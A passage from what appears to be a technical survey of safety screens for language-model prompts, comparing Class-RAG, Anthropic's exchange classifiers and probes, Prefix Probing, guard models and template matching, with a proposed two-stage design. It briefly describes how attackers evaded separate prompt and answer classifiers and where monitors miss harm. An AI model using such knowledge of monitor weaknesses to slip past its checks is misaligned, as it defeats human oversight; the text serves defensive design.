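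Class-RAG is also easier to make stricter than more permissive. When Chen and colleagues reversed all the labels in the library, the system changed its verdict on 99.5% of the safe prompts but only 12.3% of the unsafe ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the safety training of the underlying model, Llama 3. An operator who discovers a new attack could therefore add it as an unsafe example and expect a quick effect, but adding a safe example might not stop a false alarm.

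The examples Class-RAG retrieves can help a person understand its classification, much as a matched template could in the IBM method. But Class-RAG's language model also receives the whole prompt, so it still has the context when the examples are a poor match.

### Classifiers that also read the answer

Anthropic's original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what to allow and what to block. Attackers got around it with prompts and answers that each looked harmless on their own. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and the answer together while the model is writing the answer.

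The two-stage arrangement described earlier then reduced the computation the system needed. In the newest version, the first stage is a probe that reads the protected model's internal activity and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier. The table shows the results when people tried to obtain detailed answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Relative cost |
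|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest improvement is that the newest version needs less computation. It also has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but the difference between one vulnerability and two is too small to establish that it is safer than the exchange classifier alone. Its refusal rate is a smaller improvement than the 0.38% reported for the original system suggests, because Anthropic's later implementation of separate classifiers refused only 0.073%.

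*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) makes a more general case for waiting until at least part of the answer has been generated. Its data consist of 41,944 pairs of prompts and answers from seven models. At least 93% of the answers to prompts labelled malicious were safe, and 8.5% of the prompts got a harmful answer from any of the models. Guard models trained to predict whether an exchange would be harmful had an AUPRC of 0.05 to 0.51 with the prompt alone, and up to 0.885 with the answer as well. With the first third of the answer, they reached about 85% to 95% of their score with the whole answer.

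The researchers conclude that rejecting every harmful-looking prompt blocks mostly safe exchanges. This probably overstates the drawback of blocking, because many of the safe answers were presumably refusals, and a user loses little if a screen blocks a request the model would have refused anyway. But the gap between 0.51 and 0.885 is a serious problem for any method that reads only the prompt, including IBM's.

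### Detectors that use the protected model

A probe takes the numbers a language model has already computed while processing a text, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds them up. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 calculations per token for a model with 27 billion parameters. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion calculations per token, over 20,000 times as many.

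The probe also made different mistakes from the separate classifiers, so combining it with one of them stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers. The best mixture was chosen using the test data, which can exaggerate the benefit, but weighting both parts equally worked almost as well. On its own, however, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

Prefix Probing, the method that Yang and colleagues developed, uses the model's output probabilities instead. It measures how likely the model is to begin its answer with a refusal, such as "Sorry, I cannot", or with agreement, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help". The score is

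s = (average log-probability of refusal openings) − (average log-probability of agreement openings).

Suppose these averages are −0.5 and −2.0 for a harmful prompt, and −3.0 and −0.4 for a harmless one. The scores are then 1.5 and −2.6, so a threshold of 0 would flag only the harmful prompt.

On eight models, Prefix Probing had average F1 scores of 79 to 86 and added only 3 to 15 milliseconds, because it reused the model's earlier computation on the prompt. Its performance depended on the choice of openings. With handwritten openings on Qwen3 8B, a random harmful prompt had a 0.299 chance of scoring higher than a random harmless one, which is worse than guessing. The chance rose to 0.840 with openings found by an automatic search.

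Prefix Probing depends on the model's tendency to refuse. If the model would answer a harmful question, the score will probably be low, and the screen will miss the prompts for which it is most needed. Some detectors that read internal activity may have the same weakness. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares such monitors with the model's own behaviour at the same false alarm rate and finds no advantage for the monitors. One detector in the study, Latent Guard, is trained on harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered, so it could be learning to predict refusals instead of harm.

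### The methods side by side

The table below brings together what each method reads, how well it did and how much time or computing it needs.

| Method | Text judged | Measured results | Delay or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template classification | Variable part, perhaps with its template | None for the patented method; recall of 33% for IBM's sentence matching, with no false alarms on 31 prompts | About 55 ms for sentence matching |
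| Keyword filter | Listed words | 65% accuracy, 7.7% false positives | 11 ms |
| Small detector (APD) | Whole prompt | 92% accuracy, 3.7% false positives | 12 ms |
| Guard model | Whole prompt | 90.5% recall, 4.3% false positives (HaloGuard, 0.8B) | 26–73 ms (GLiGuard); 423–486 ms (Qwen3Guard, 8B) |
| Guard model with a written policy | Whole prompt and policy | F1 of 0.79 on standard harms (Granite Guardian 4.1) | Higher if the model writes out its reasoning |
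| Example lookup (Class-RAG) | Whole prompt and four examples | AUPRC of 0.79 after adding examples | A search and one run of an 8B model |
| Anthropic's 2026 system | Prompt and answer | 1 serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, 0.05% of traffic refused | 3.5% of the cost of separate classifiers |
| Prefix Probing | Whole prompt, as processed by the protected model | F1 of 79–86 out of 100 | 3–15 ms |

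Only the keyword filter and APD were run on the same prompts in the same test, so only their results can be ranked against each other. The other figures come from tests with different prompts, hardware and definitions of harm. For example, Anthropic's system covers a few kinds of weapons, while HaloGuard covers general safety.

The methods also differ in how much work they need after the operator installs them.

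| Method | Adding a new case | Explaining a decision | Unfamiliar wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template classification | Add a template; a new kind of harm may require retraining | Can show the template and the words graded as harmful | May match no template or the wrong one |
| Keyword filter | Add a word | Shows the word | Misses it |
| Small detector (APD) | Retrain | Gives a label; the part it removes may be a clue | Accuracy fell from 92% to 90% on new attacks |
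| Guard model | Retrain | Often names a category of harm | Often copes, but role-play or an unfamiliar script can mislead it |
| Guard model with a written policy | Edit the policy | Can write a reason, which may not be the real one | Similar to other guard models |
| Example lookup (Class-RAG) | Add an example | Can show the examples | Weak until the library has similar examples |
| Anthropic's 2026 system | Change the rules, generate new examples and retrain | Gives a score | The answer can reveal what the prompt hid |
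| Prefix Probing | Adjust the openings or the threshold | Gives a score | Depends on whether the protected model would refuse |

### When templates are useful

Templates are most useful for repetitive traffic, such as prompts from business forms. If a travel company's form produces "List the visa rules for a citizen of [country] visiting [country]", the operator can review the fixed wording once and accept only country names in the gaps. This check is faster and more predictable than a guard model, and it can't misclassify an unusual country name as a threat.

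A template also makes it possible to repair a prompt instead of refusing it. A guard model normally classifies the whole prompt, so a user with a long request may not know what to change. A template system can flag one phrase and leave the rest alone.

However, a company with this kind of traffic has usually written the templates itself, so it doesn't need the IBM method to derive them. Deriving templates is more useful to someone who sees only the finished prompts, such as an IT department that monitors what employees send to an outside chatbot. But many of those prompts will be free conversation, where templates work worst.

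Whole-prompt models suit mixed traffic better. They keep the words that distinguish a children's story from a robbery plan, and they don't need to match a prompt to a template before classifying it. They also have published results on thousands of prompts, while the patented method has none. A whole-prompt guard model is therefore the better choice for a developer who can run only one screen, unless nearly all of the prompts come from a few known templates.

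### A combined design

A developer who can run two screens could use templates for the predictable prompts and a guard model for the rest:

1. The system compares the prompt with a small set of templates that a person has reviewed, using exact search patterns instead of embeddings.
2. If the prompt fits a pattern and every gap contains an allowed value, such as a country name, it goes straight to the language model.
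3. Every other prompt goes to a guard model, which reads all of it. This includes prompts that fit a template but have free text in a gap.
4. If the guard model flags a prompt that fits a template, the system replaces the variable part with a harmless value and runs the guard model again.
5. If the new version passes, the system shows the user the original variable part and asks her to change it. If the guard model still flags the prompt, the system refuses it.
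6. Prompts near the guard model's threshold go to a larger model or a person.

Step 1 uses exact patterns rather than embeddings. With embeddings, a prompt that merely resembled an approved form could match it in step 2 and skip the guard model.

Step 4 uses the template to find which part of a prompt is harmful, without asking a classifier to grade a phrase out of context. In "Give me a step-by-step plan for [robbing a bank]", replacing the variable part with "opening a bank account" should remove the flag, so the system would ask about those three words. In "Write a message humiliating [my neighbour]", replacing the neighbour with a colleague should leave the flag in place, because the harm is in the fixed part. Only flagged prompts that fit a template need the second run, so it adds little to the total computation.

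Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts a day, nearly all harmless, and 54,000 pass the check in step 2, leaving 46,000 for the guard model. At a false positive rate of 4.3%, the guard model would wrongly flag about 1,980 prompts instead of 4,300, assuming prompts from forms are as likely to be wrongly flagged as the rest. The reduction would be much smaller for a service whose forms contain mostly free text, because those prompts would still need the guard model.

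Running a check that takes little compute before one that takes more is already common. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI uses a fast classifier to detect whether a text is about biology before running a slower check. An operator who adds templates in front of a guard model can measure what the templates miss by also sending the guard model a random sample of the prompts they approved and having a person review any that it flags.
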